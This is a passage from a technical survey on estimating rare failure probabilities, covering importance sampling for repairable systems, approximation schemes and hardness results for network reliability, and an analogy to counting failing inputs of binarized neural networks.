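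The two versions perform differently on the A-and-B system. The lowest power of ε is 2 after a first A failure and 1 after a first B failure. The simple version therefore gives the first jump a weight of 1 × ε² for an A and (ε/4) × ε for a B, so it starts with an A failure in four runs out of five. Each path has an original probability of ε², so the second moment is ε⁴/0.8 + ε⁴/0.2 = 6.25ε⁴. Dividing by π² = 4ε⁴ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 9/16 in the limit, compared with 2 for balanced biasing. The second version uses v = 4ε after a B failure, because any of the four A components can fail next. This makes the two weights equal, so each path has a sampling probability of about ½ and the relative variance tends to zero.

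The backward search also provides the total probability of the dominant paths, so the simulation only has to estimate the rest. The better of two ways to do this is to compute numerically how often the changed distribution follows a dominant path, and to simulate only the average likelihood ratio of the other runs. On the deferred-repair system at ε = 0.01, this narrowed the 95% confidence interval from ±0.006% to ±0.0001%. The more obvious method, which counts each run along a dominant path as zero and adds the known total at the end, widened the interval to ±0.12%. Nearly every run had been returning almost exactly π, and replacing most of these values with zeros creates variance.

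### Checks and comparisons at equal time

For the distributed database system, Reijsbergen and colleagues compared Path-ZVA with the numerical solver PRISM under three repair rules and four values of ε (0.1, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.003). Ten of the twelve 95% confidence intervals contain PRISM's value. The other two are both for the rule with a technician for each type. At ε = 0.1, Path-ZVA gave 2.997 × 10⁻³ ± 6.8%, and PRISM gave 3.441 × 10⁻³. At ε = 0.03, Path-ZVA gave 1.802 × 10⁻⁴ ± 1.7%, and PRISM gave 1.859 × 10⁻⁴. These two estimates are about four standard errors too low, which is unlikely to be due to chance. At these larger values of ε, paths that are not dominant still contribute a lot, and the simulation may miss some of them.

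PRISM was also faster on this system. Path-ZVA is more useful when the full model is too large. When repairs follow the order of failure, a rule PRISM cannot handle, Path-ZVA gave an estimate of 1.066 × 10⁻⁵ ± 2.5% at ε = 0.003. On Carrasco's fault-tolerant database system, which has 14.8 billion states, the forward search visited 87 states and found another 1,060 on the border. On his control system, which has 1.9 trillion states, it visited 116 and found another 2,928 on the border.

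The comparison on these two systems used about two minutes of simulation per method. The entries below show efficiency relative to crude Monte Carlo, with search time included. In the first version of the database system, all failure rates are of order ε, and in the second some are of order ε².

| Method | Database, first version | Database, second version | Control system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced failure biasing | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
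| Path-ZVA, lowest power of ε | 1,179 | 1,011 | 610 |
| Path-ZVA, all dominant paths | 1,848 | 888 | 3,627 |
| Carrasco's 2006 method, as printed | 268 | 285 | 8,113 |
| Carrasco's 2006 method, recalculated | about 1,300 | about 1,500 | about 43,000 |

Balanced biasing did worse than crude simulation on all three systems because its runs are so long. The printed ratios for Carrasco's method are about a fifth of what the interval widths and computing times in the same table imply, so the last row gives recalculated values. By these values, his method is about as good as Path-ZVA on the first database system, somewhat better on the second, and twelve times better on the control system. Reijsbergen and colleagues call this comparison "at best indicative" because Carrasco's times come from his own paper, which used different hardware.

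They attribute the advantage of Carrasco's method on the control system to paths that leave the region Path-ZVA searches. These paths contribute much of the system's failure probability, and Carrasco's method uses the distance to failure from every state. Path-ZVA's search also took about eight minutes on this system, four times as long as the simulation.

A user of Path-ZVA must choose a power of ε for each jump when the model's rates are ordinary numbers. If every jump gets power 0, the whole model becomes one high-probability cycle, and the program tries to solve it numerically. If ε is just below 1 and the powers are very large, the simulation concentrates on the most likely path and underestimates π. Reijsbergen and colleagues fix a value such as ε = 0.001 and give each jump the smallest power that leaves a remaining factor above ε. For example, a jump of probability 0.00005 gets power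 1, because 0.00005 = 0.05 × ε.

### Reliable components and redundant ones

All the methods above work best when a system is reliable because its parts seldom fail, rather than because many of them must fail together. According to Reijsbergen and colleagues, redundancy weakens Path-ZVA in two ways. It enlarges the region to search, and if all components differ and k of them must fail, the number of states to visit can grow like 2ᵏ. It also creates a huge number of paths only slightly less likely than the dominant ones. Unless ε is very small, these can contribute more in total than the dominant paths.

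In L'Ecuyer and Tuffin's experiments with twelve components per type, the relative error per run was 0.78 at ε = 0.001 but 64.5 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.1, when one component of the second type is down, the others fail at a combined rate of about 3.1 and the repair rate is 1, so the next event is usually another failure. System failure is rare only because it requires eleven components of one type to be down together. The system can reach that point through many combinations of failures and repairs, which a single most likely path represents poorly.

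The same thing happens in networks. Tuffin tested a family of networks whose smallest cuts have k edges and whose shortest paths have three. He raised the edge failure probability q along with k to keep the unreliability near 10⁻⁸. Besides the most probable cut, which gives too low a value for U, he tried the most reliable path, which gives too high a value by ignoring all other paths. The last two columns show the relative error per run:

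| k | q | Using the most probable cut | Using the most reliable path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00007 | 0.33 | 66 |
| 10 | 0.1245 | 1.8 | 110 |
| 50 | 0.4665 | 31 | 26 |
| 200 | 0.655 | 44 | 3.9 |

At k = 200, the most probable cut has probability 1.8 × 10⁻³⁷, 29 orders of magnitude below the unreliability. The estimate based on this cut was 4.8 × 10⁻⁹, less than half the path-based estimate of 1.13 × 10⁻⁸.

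*An Adaptive Zero-Variance Importance Sampling Approximation for Static Network Dependability Evaluation* combines the two approximations in a weighted average, since one is always too low and the other too high, and uses pilot runs to find the best weight. Tuffin reports results for the transport network of the telephone company ANTEL. At q = 10⁻⁴ the network's unreliability is about 7.3 × 10⁻⁷, some 70 times the probability of its most probable cut. The relative error per run was 25 with the path approximation alone and 2.8 with the tuned average.

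## Polynomial-time guarantees for network reliability, 1995 to 2026

A proof of bounded relative error keeps the network fixed while failures become rarer, and the bound can be enormous for a large network, as it was for permutation Monte Carlo on the network with 50 two-edge routes. The same happens if k separate routes join two terminals, each route is a row of ℓ edges, and every edge fails with the same probability. The relative variance then tends to C(kℓ, k)/ℓᵏ − 1, where C(kℓ, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the kℓ edges:

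| Routes and edges per route | Edges in total | Limit of the relative variance | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,730 | 173,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.7 × 10⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁹ |

The relative error is bounded in every row, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of routes.

A fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) is an algorithm that accepts any network, any edge probabilities and any accuracy η, and returns an estimate within a factor 1 ± η of the true value with probability at least 3/4. Its running time must stay below a fixed polynomial in the input size and 1/η. The 3/4 is arbitrary, because taking the median of several independent runs makes errors much rarer. If each run is wrong a quarter of the time, the median of 25 runs is wrong less than 0.4% of the time.

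The size of the input includes the digits of the probabilities, and a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ takes only about 30 binary digits. An FPRAS may therefore take somewhat longer for rarer failures, but not a billion times longer, which rules out crude Monte Carlo. The dependence on 1/η also matters, because Provan and Ball had proved that even approximating a network's reliability is #P-complete if the user can ask for an exponentially small error, which also takes few digits to write down.

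With a bound on the relative variance, a user would know how many runs are enough, but Paredes and colleagues point out that the bound is typically unknown for a given network. They tested a general procedure that first estimates the variance and then chooses the number of runs, with a guarantee on the result. It needs a number of runs roughly proportional to max(relative variance, η/U)/η², where U is the unreliability. For U = 10⁻⁹ and η = 0.2, this expression equals 5 billion even if the estimator's relative variance is only 1. On square grids, the procedure was practical only for unreliabilities above about 0.005.

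### Karger's algorithm for connecting all nodes

David Karger found the first FPRAS for a network reliability problem in 1995. It estimates the all-terminal unreliability, the probability that the working edges do not connect all the nodes. The algorithm, described in *A Randomized Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for the All Terminal Network*, treats common and rare failures differently. Let n be the number of nodes and c the number of edges in the smallest cut, where a cut now divides all the nodes into two groups. The network fails with probability at least qᶜ. If qᶜ is at least n⁻⁴, crude Monte Carlo needs only about n⁴/η² runs, up to a logarithmic factor. If qᶜ is smaller, the algorithm lists the cuts with not many more than c edges and estimates the probability that at least one of them fails.

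This works because a network has few small cuts. To see why, pick a random edge, merge its two ends, and repeat until only two nodes remain. The edges between these two form a cut of the original network. Now consider one particular minimum cut. When r nodes remain, each has at least c edges, so there are at least rc/2 edges in total, and the next merger hits one of the cut's c edges with probability at most 2/r. The cut therefore survives all the mergers with probability at least

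(1 − 2/n)(1 − 2/(n−1)) … (1 − 2/3) = 2/(n(n−1)).

Only one cut can survive, so these probabilities add up to at most 1, and there are at most n(n−1)/2 minimum cuts. A ring of n nodes reaches this limit, because any two of its edges form a minimum cut.

A similar argument shows that fewer than n²ᵅ cuts have at most αc edges, for any α ≥ 1. If qᶜ is n⁻⁴, a cut with αc edges fails with probability n⁻⁴ᵅ. Multiplying this probability by the number of cuts gives n⁻²ᵅ, so larger cuts contribute less in total even though there are more of them. For accuracy η, listing about 2n⁴/η of the smallest cuts is enough.

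The probabilities of the listed cuts add up to some number S, which is too high because several cuts can fail together. Richard Karp and Michael Luby had already found a way to correct for this by importance sampling:

1. Choose a cut with probability proportional to its own failure probability.
2. Set all its edges to down and draw the other edges as usual.
3. Return S if no earlier cut on the list has also failed, and 0 otherwise.

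A state in which three cuts have failed can be sampled in three ways, but only one of them returns S, so the average equals the probability that at least one listed cut fails. The relative variance is S/U − 1, which is less than the number of cuts on the list. For the two-terminal bridge network at q = 0.01, with its four minimal cuts, it is 0.00025.

The dodecahedron has 20 cuts with three edges, one around each node, and 30 with four edges, one around each pair of neighbours. At q = 0.001 its all-terminal unreliability is therefore about 20q³ + 30q⁴ = 2.003 × 10⁻⁸. For 10% accuracy, the theorem requires listing up to 3.2 million cuts, but the dodecahedron has only 524,287. The theorem is useful for larger networks. With 100 nodes, the list has at most about 2 × 10⁹ of the 6 × 10²⁹ cuts.

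If edges have different failure probabilities qₑ, Karger gives each edge the weight −ln qₑ and lists the cuts of smallest total weight. He bounds the running time by order mn⁴/η³ for m edges, up to logarithmic factors, but cites experiments in which the time typically grew like n³ on sparse networks. Ruoxu Cen, Jason Li and Debmalya Panigrahi have since reduced the running time much further in *Network Unreliability in Almost-Linear Time* (2025).

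### Too many cuts between two terminals

Karger's approach fails for two-terminal unreliability because two terminals can have exponentially many minimum cuts between them. The network of ten routes with ten edges each has 92 nodes and 100 edges. If any two edges on the same route fail, the nodes between them are cut off. There are 450 such pairs, well below the limit of 4,186 minimum cuts for 92 nodes. At q = 0.01, the probability that some node loses contact with the rest is about 4.2%, which crude Monte Carlo can easily estimate.

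To separate the terminals, at least one edge must fail on every route. A minimum cut consists of one edge from each, so there are ℓᵏ = 10¹⁰ minimum cuts. Each fails with probability 10⁻²⁰, which makes the leading term of the unreliability 10⁻¹⁰. The exact value is

(1 − (1−q)^ℓ)ᵏ = (1 − 0.99¹⁰)¹⁰ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹.

The leading term is 57% too high because it counts a state more than once when a route has lost several edges.

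Karger's counting theorem doesn't help here. With k routes, the cuts between the terminals have k edges, which is k/2 times the size of the network's smallest cut. The theorem's upper bound on the number of these cuts is then nᵏ, which is not polynomial because k can grow with the network. Karger's method does extend to two terminals if the smallest cut between them is at most a constant multiple of the size of the smallest cut anywhere in the network.

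In this network, a program can draw random cuts without listing them all, by picking one edge from each route at random, so the length of the list does not matter. The Karp–Luby estimator then has a relative variance of only 0.57. Drawing a random minimum cut from a general network, however, is a hard problem.

### Reliability and unreliability as separate problems

As the bounds for Tanguy's ladder showed, a nearly exact value for the reliability can still give a badly wrong unreliability. If the unreliability U is 10⁻⁹, finding it to within 10% requires knowing the reliability to within 10⁻¹⁰. If an algorithm's running time grows like 1/η², where η is the allowed error in the reliability, reaching that accuracy takes 10¹⁶ times as long as reaching 1%.

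The same problem arises in reverse when a network almost never works. For example, a path of 100 edges that each work half the time has a reliability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Karger's algorithm would correctly return an unreliability close to 1, but that estimate is too coarse to show how small the reliability is.

About two decades after Karger, Heng Guo and Mark Jerrum found an FPRAS for all-terminal reliability in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for All-Terminal Network Reliability* (2019). They replace each edge with two arcs, one in each direction, each working independently with the edge's probability. They then choose a root node and draw a random state. While some nodes cannot reach the root, the algorithm finds the smallest groups of nodes with no working arc leading out and redraws only the arcs that start in those groups. The final state has exactly the distribution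 of a random state conditioned on every node reaching the root, and Guo and Jerrum proved that the expected number of redraws is polynomial.

Samples of working networks are enough to estimate how rare they are. Suppose that edge e works with probability p, and that it works in a share s of the states in which all nodes are connected. Then

R(G) = p R(G with e merged) / s,

where R is the reliability. The samples provide s, which is never below p, and repeating the step n − 1 times reduces the network to a single node.

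### Counting with a logic solver

Paredes and colleagues obtained guarantees for unreliability with any set of terminals, including the two-terminal case, by reducing the problem to counting failed states. This works directly if every edge fails with probability ½. Other probabilities require replacing an edge with several edges that each fail with probability ½. For example, an edge that works with probability 5/8 becomes a single edge in parallel with a two-edge route, since ½ + ½ × ¼ = 5/8. In general, the replacement uses one edge for each binary digit of the probability.

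The paper then writes the failed states as a logical formula. The formula holds if every node can be coloured red or blue so that at least one terminal is red, at least one is blue, and every working edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Such a colouring exists exactly when the terminals are not all connected. In the paper's example, the terminals are opposite corners of a square. Three edges fail with probability ½ and the fourth with probability 3/8, and the network has six edges after the replacement. The formula holds for 33 of the 64 states. This matches a direct calculation, since the two routes between the terminals fail with probabilities 3/4 and 11/16, and their product is 33/64.

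An approximate counter adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to count one by one, and then doubles that count once for each constraint. It finds the remaining solutions with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution. Because that problem is NP-complete, the method is efficient only if we count each call to the solver as a single step, so it is not an FPRAS.

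This method also needs more computation when failures are rare, because it replaces an edge that fails with probability 2⁻¹⁵ with 15 edges. Paredes and colleagues tested it on grids with edge failure probabilities of ½, ⅛ and 1/32, and on 58 power transmission networks in the United States with an edge failure probability of ⅛. To avoid running out of time, they required only an estimate within a factor of 1.8 with 80% confidence. The actual errors were much smaller, but some runs still did not finish. They conclude that the method is practical for edge failure probabilities around 0.1, such as after a natural disaster. On the all-terminal problem, a newer algorithm by Karger was practical even for rare failures.

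### From acyclic networks to general ones

Two-terminal reliability still had no FPRAS for general networks. Guo and Jerrum's success with all-terminal reliability suggests generating random working states here too. A common method changes one edge at a time and rejects any change that disconnects the terminals. But suppose two long routes join s and t and most edges are down. If only the first route works, none of its edges can fail until every edge on the second route works at once, which takes exponentially long.

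Weiming Feng and Heng Guo solved the problem for directed networks without cycles in *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs* (2023). An earlier result by Marcelo Arenas and colleagues on a class of counting problems also covers this case. The nodes of an acyclic network, unlike those of a network with cycles, can be ordered so that every arc points forward. A program that follows this order reaches each node only after processing every node that can lead to it.

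In August 2026 Feng, Yucheng Fu and Guo released *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, a preprint with an FPRAS for general networks, directed or undirected, which they have since revised. The first version avoids the problem of the two long routes by marking one node that s can reach. Any reachable node can be marked, so the simulation can move the mark back to s, rearrange the arcs freely, and then move the mark out along another route. To keep nodes that are hard to reach from being marked too rarely, each node needs a weight close to 1 divided by its probability of being reached, but the algorithm has to estimate that probability. It therefore starts with every arc working and lowers their probability of working in small steps, using the estimates from each step to set the weights for the next. With 100 nodes and arcs that work 1% of the time, this takes up to about 1,840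 steps.

According to the preprint, the key ideas came from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model. Guo had run the model on the undirected problem for more than ten hours without success, and Feng had a similar experience. Fu instead asked it to extend the 2023 result beyond acyclic networks. After 20 to 21 hours, the model produced an algorithm, which the three researchers checked and simplified before writing the proofs.

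### Saved searches

The revised version replaces this algorithm with a faster one, developed with heavy use of a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The new algorithm is based on an ordinary search of the network from s. When the search visits a node, it draws the states of the arcs leaving that node and adds any newly discovered nodes to a stack of nodes to visit. When the search takes a node v from the stack, the program can save the search by recording v and the set of nodes discovered so far. The search has not yet drawn the states of any arcs leaving v or leaving undiscovered nodes, so the program can resume from this point many times with fresh random draws. Splitting methods reuse promising states in a similar way.

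Feng and colleagues first describe a simple version, which deals with one node at a time. For each node it has finished, it keeps an estimate of the probability that s reaches that node, together with a pool of searches saved there. At the start, only s is finished, with probability 1. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. For every arc from a finished node to an unfinished one, multiply the estimate at its start by the arc's probability of working. The arc with the largest product leads to the next node, v.
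2. For each finished node u, let γᵤ be the probability that at least one arc from u to an unfinished node works. Multiply γᵤ by the estimate for u, and let Φ be the sum of these products over all finished nodes.
3. Choose a finished node u with probability proportional to its product, pick a saved search from its pool, and resume it under the condition that at least one of those arcs works. If it reaches v without passing through another finished node, save it in v's pool. Do this M times.
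4. The estimate for v is Φ times the share of the M searches that reached v.

The bridge network shows how this makes a rare connection easy to observe. Let each edge work with probability only 0.01, and replace it with two arcs in opposite directions. (Michael Ball proved in 1980 that this does not change the probability that s reaches t. A search never needs both arcs, because the second leads back to a node it has already discovered.) With perfect estimates and pools, the rounds are:

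| Next node | Φ | Share of searches that reach it | Probability that s reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0199 | 50.7% | 0.010099 |
| b | 0.010201 | 99.0% | 0.010099 |
| t | 2.0198 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | 2.0195 × 10⁻⁴ |

In crude Monte Carlo, only one run in about 5,000 connects the terminals. Here at least half the searches succeed in every round.

In any network with m arcs, if the earlier estimates are exact, at least one search in m succeeds on average, however rare the connection is. Φ is at most the sum of the products in step 1 over all arcs from finished to unfinished nodes. The algorithm picks the arc with the largest product, and that product is at most the probability that s reaches v. Φ is therefore at most m times this probability, which gives the one-in-m bound.

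### Why the errors do not build up

Each round reuses the estimates and saved searches of earlier rounds, so an early error could affect all later rounds. To control this, Feng and colleagues define the prediction for each round as the value the estimate for t would have if the algorithm kept the current pools and calculated the rest exactly. Before the first round, the only pool contains the untouched search at s, so the prediction is the true reliability. After the last round, it is the algorithm's output.

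Each round replaces one part of the exact calculation with a random sample that has the same average. The expected change in the prediction is therefore zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the sequence of predictions is a martingale and the output is unbiased. The changes in different rounds are also uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. With n nodes, the relative variance is at most 2n³m/M. Setting M = 2n³m/(η²δ) makes this bound η²δ, and by Chebyshev's inequality the estimate is then within a factor 1 ± η of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

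The guarantee requires far more searches than small networks need. The bridge has six useful arcs, so for η = 0.1 and δ = ¼ the formula gives 307,200 searches per round, although a few hundred would be enough. The simple version takes time of order n⁴m²/(η²δ).

The main algorithm deals with several nodes in one round, so that the largest probability among the unfinished nodes at least halves each time. For undirected networks, it first merges nodes that are almost certain to be connected. Up to logarithmic factors, its running time is of order

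m + n²/η²,

compared with at least m⁵/η² for the first version. On a network with 1,000 nodes and 2,000 edges, n² is a million and m⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁶.

A second preprint soon extended the result to other kinds of connection. Chen and Liu (2026), in *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids*, solve a general counting problem about matroids, which generalize linear independence. One application is estimating the probability that a root can reach every node of a general directed network, a case Guo and Jerrum had left open. Another is estimating the probability that several routes with no shared nodes join two groups of terminals. Their general algorithm takes time of order n¹³/η², where n is the number of elements in the matroids, though they did not try to optimize it. For 30 elements, n¹³ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁹.

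### Why unreliability remains hard

The new algorithms estimate the probability of a connection, even when it is very small. For a highly reliable network, we want the probability of losing the connection instead. Feng and colleagues prove that this probability is probably much harder to approximate, by relating it to a counting problem known as #BIS.

In a bipartite graph, the nodes form two groups, L and R, and every edge joins a node in L to a node in R. An independent set is a set of nodes with no edge between any two of them. #BIS is the problem of counting the independent sets in a bipartite graph. Nobody has found an FPRAS for #BIS or proved that approximating it is NP-hard, and researchers conjecture that no FPRAS exists. A problem is #BIS-hard if an FPRAS for it would yield one for #BIS.

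The proof uses a construction by Provan and Ball, which adds two terminals, s and t, to a bipartite graph with sides L and R and m edges. For each edge between u in L and v in R, the construction creates a three-edge route s–u–v–t. The m routes share nodes but not edges, so every cut between the terminals contains at least m edges.

A cut divides the nodes between the side of s and the side of t. We mark the nodes of L on the side of t and the nodes of R on the side of s. If both u and v are marked, the route s–u–v–t crosses the cut three times; otherwise it crosses once. The cut therefore has m edges plus two for every edge between marked nodes, and it is a minimum cut exactly when the marked nodes form an independent set. So the number of minimum cuts equals the number of independent sets, Z. For example, a bipartite graph of k separate edges has 3ᵏ independent sets, and the construction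 turns it into k separate routes of three edges, with 3ᵏ minimum cuts.

Next, suppose that every edge in the new network fails with a small probability q. With n nodes in the bipartite graph, the unreliability U satisfies

Z qᵐ(1−q)²ᵐ ≤ U ≤ Z qᵐ + 2ⁿqᵐ⁺².

If q is small enough, somewhat below 2^(−n/2), both bounds are close to Zqᵐ. Dividing an accurate estimate of U by qᵐ then gives an accurate estimate of Z.

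Two-terminal unreliability is #BIS-hard even if every edge works with the same fixed probability, whatever its value. Feng and colleagues show this by replacing each extremely reliable edge with r parallel two-edge routes. If each new edge works with probability p, the replacement fails with probability (1 − p²)ʳ, which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for p = 0.9 and r = 10. Since r needs to grow only in proportion to n, the network stays polynomial in size. Feng and Guo had already proved that the problem is #BIS-hard in directed acyclic networks.

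The result also limits estimators with bounded relative error. If each run of an unbiased estimator takes polynomial time and its relative variance is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the network, averaging enough runs gives an FPRAS. So if the conjecture about #BIS is right, no such estimator exists for two-terminal unreliability. Permutation Monte Carlo and importance sampling guided by small cuts can have bounded relative error on each network, but under the conjecture the bound must grow faster than any polynomial on some families of networks.

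Many benchmark networks are easier than this. If a network can be drawn without crossing edges and with both terminals on its outer boundary, every cut between the terminals corresponds to a path in the dual network, whose nodes are the regions between the edges. The unreliability is then the probability that failed edges form such a path. This is a two-terminal reliability, so the algorithm of Feng and colleagues can estimate it with a guarantee, even for very small q. The method works for square grids with terminals at opposite corners and for the bridge. The bridge's dual is another bridge, so the table of saved searches above also gives its unreliability at q = 0.01. The method does not apply to the dodecahedron with terminals at opposite corners, because those corners do not share a face, although the network can be drawn without crossings.

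It is not known whether approximating two-terminal unreliability in general networks is exactly as hard as #BIS or harder. Feng and colleagues consider it plausible that the problem is NP-hard to approximate and also plausible that an FPRAS for #BIS would solve it, and they decline to make a conjecture. Leslie Ann Goldberg, Rob Gysel and John Lapinskas proved in 2016 that it is NP-hard to approximate a related quantity, the number of minimal cuts of all sizes between two terminals.

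## Discrete-input neural networks as a problem of the same kind, 2019 to 2026

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose an experimenter draws each token of a prompt independently from a known distribution, and the model always outputs its highest-scoring next token. Whether it outputs some particular unwanted token is then a fixed function of independent random inputs, just as a network's failure is a fixed function of independent edge states. The two problems match term by term:

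| Reliability problem | Neural network with discrete inputs |
|---|---|
| Component | Position in the input |
| State of the component | Token or bit in that position |
| Structure function | Whether the output is the unwanted one |
| Minimal cut | Minimal failing partial input |

A minimal failing partial input fixes the tokens in some positions so that the network fails whatever the other positions contain. If we free any one of the fixed positions, failure is no longer guaranteed.

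This correspondence is an inference from the definitions, but research on the two problems already overlaps. Paredes and colleagues reduced network unreliability to counting the solutions of a logical formula, and Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) applied the same approach to a class of neural networks in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*. Kuldeep Meel co-authored both papers.

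### A toy case with six positions

Take a network that reads six digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. It fails if positions 1–4 are all 7 or positions 3–6 are all 7. Each pattern has probability 10⁻⁴, and both occur together with probability 10⁻⁶, so

π = 2 × 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 1.99 × 10⁻⁴.

This is also the two-terminal unreliability of a small network. Let a 7 in position i mean that edge i is down, which has probability 0.1. Edges 1 and 2 each join terminal s to a middle node, edges 5 and 6 each join that node to terminal t, and edges 3 and 4 each join s directly to t. The terminals are disconnected when edges 1 to 4 are all down or edges 3 to 6 are all down, and these two patterns are the minimal cuts.

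Now let a 0 in position 5 cancel the first pattern. That pattern then causes failure only nine times in ten, and

π = 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 1.89 × 10⁻⁴.

The input 777712 still fails but 777702 does not, although both have 7s in the same places. The set of "down" components therefore no longer determines the outcome. If we treat the 0 as another kind of fault, a fault has repaired a failed system, so the structure function is not monotone. The first pattern also splits into nine minimal failing partial inputs, one for each nonzero digit in position 5, which makes ten in total.

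In this example we could restore monotonicity by ranking the digits in position 5, with 0 as the best and 7 as the worst. But no ranking works if a 0 in position 5 also causes failure in some other context, such as when positions 1 and 2 are both 3.

Suppose an engineer working on the original version finds the failing input 777712 and recognizes the first pattern. The engineer makes each of positions 1–4 a 7 with probability 0.99, divides the remaining 1% equally among the other digits, and leaves the probabilities for positions 5 and 6 unchanged. The first pattern now occurs in 96% of runs. The second occurs without the first in about one run in 5,100, so an experiment of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of including no such run. In that case, the estimate is about 1.00 × 10⁻⁴, half the true value, with a computed relative error of 0.6%.

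The true relative variance of one run is about 169,000, compared with 5,000 for crude Monte Carlo. Most of this variance comes from inputs such as 127777, which are about 83 times rarer under the changed distribution than under the original. Simple failure biasing failed in the same way when it missed the dominant paths of a repairable system.

The engineer could still have changed the probabilities at each position independently. If pilot runs find both patterns, the cross-entropy rule always sets positions 3 and 4 to 7 and sets each of the others to 7 with probability 0.55, which gives a relative variance of 4.5. Because Karp and Luby's estimator does not require monotonicity, its relative variance is even lower, about 0.005 in either version of the toy case. But the engineer would need the complete list of patterns to use it.

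### Failures that need many inputs to agree

In the toy case, four symbols are enough to cause failure, but a single neuron can behave very differently. In a binarized neural network, each neuron outputs 0 or 1 and each weight is +1 or −1. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that such a neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least k of its n inputs are true, after reversing each input whose weight is −1. Reliability engineers study this condition in k-out-of-n systems.

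If a neuron has 100 random input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and fires when at least 75 of them are 1, it fires with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. Any set of 75 positions filled with 1s is a minimal failing partial input, so there are 2.4 × 10²³ of them. Each has probability 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, which is 16 orders of magnitude below the total. An approximation based on the most probable cut would therefore be useless, as it was for highly redundant networks.

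The probability of this event is nevertheless easy to estimate. If we make each bit a 1 with probability 0.75, the relative variance is 4.6, and about 460 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 350 million for crude Monte Carlo. Changing the distribution this way works without a list of cuts because every bit contributes equally to the sum, so we only have to move the average.

An exact answer is also easy to compute, because a decision diagram can process the bits in order and track only the number of 1s so far, which takes at most 5,050 decision nodes. A whole layer is harder because its neurons reverse different inputs, so the diagram has to keep a separate count for each neuron. With 50 neurons, an upper bound on the number of combinations of counts is 101⁵⁰, although many of these cannot occur. The width of a layer therefore limits this method much as the width of a ladder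 limits Tanguy's matrices.

### Counting failing inputs of binarized networks

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that translates a binarized network and a property of its inputs and outputs into a logical formula. An approximate counter then estimates how many solutions the formula has. If r of the 2ⁿ possible inputs have the property, a uniformly random input has it with probability r/2ⁿ. One example is the property that an input differs from a given image in at most k bits but the network classifies it differently. Even for an image of 100 bits, about 75 million inputs differ from it in exactly five bits.

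Baluta and colleagues tested 84 networks trained on handwritten digits or census data. The networks had one to three internal layers, 50 to 200 neurons per layer and up to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems within the 24-hour limit. Its running time did not depend on the true count, so rare properties took no longer than common ones. The method of Paredes and colleagues slows down for rare failures because it must convert every edge probability to ½. Uniform input bits need no such conversion. Other input distributions would require weighted counting, which Baluta and colleagues leave to future work.

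Yang and colleagues report faster counting on a benchmark of 960 problems from the same research. They gave their solver a direct representation of neurons, so that it no longer had to translate each one into a large number of logical clauses. The approximate counters returned an answer within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with 80% confidence:

| Counter | Type of answer | Problems solved, out of 960 |
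|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | approximate | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN, with neurons represented directly | approximate | 868 |

A second exact counter solved none. Yang and colleagues say earlier solving methods of this kind were limited to "toy-sized" networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers.

Their method can also produce a certificate that a separate program checks. Within the time limit, it counted and certified 827 problems, compared with 41 for the earlier certified method. While developing it, they found a bug in their solver that ordinary testing would have had trouble detecting. Such checks are valuable for reference answers, which can contain errors like the misprinted reliability value in Fratta and Montanari's 1978 paper. But a certified answer within a factor of 1.8 is too rough to measure an estimator's relative error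 of 10%, which would require exact counts like Ganak's.

Other researchers compiled binarized networks into decision diagrams. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, used the diagrams to compute a network's average robustness. In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, translated blocks of the network into counting conditions before building the diagram.

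When weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the number of 1s among the inputs no longer determines a neuron's sum, because different sets of inputs with the same number of 1s can have different sums. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) cites an earlier method for a single real-valued neuron whose decision diagram can grow like 2^(n/2) for n inputs, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. *QVIP* (2022) concludes that methods based on decision diagrams are hard to extend to networks that store each number with several bits. Language models store their weights this way, so the exact methods for binarized networks do not carry over to them in practice.

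### Why no general guarantee is likely

A two-terminal network always has a failing state, because the terminals are disconnected when every edge is down, but a neural network may have none. Deciding whether it has one can be as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be satisfied.

For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", one neuron can check the first bracket by firing if at least one of A and B is true. Another fires if A is false or C is true, and an output neuron fires if both of these fire. The output is 1 for exactly the four of the eight assignments that satisfy the formula. The same construction works for any formula in this form. Baluta and colleagues prove that it can be built from binarized neurons and preserves the number of solutions, so counting failing inputs is #P-hard.

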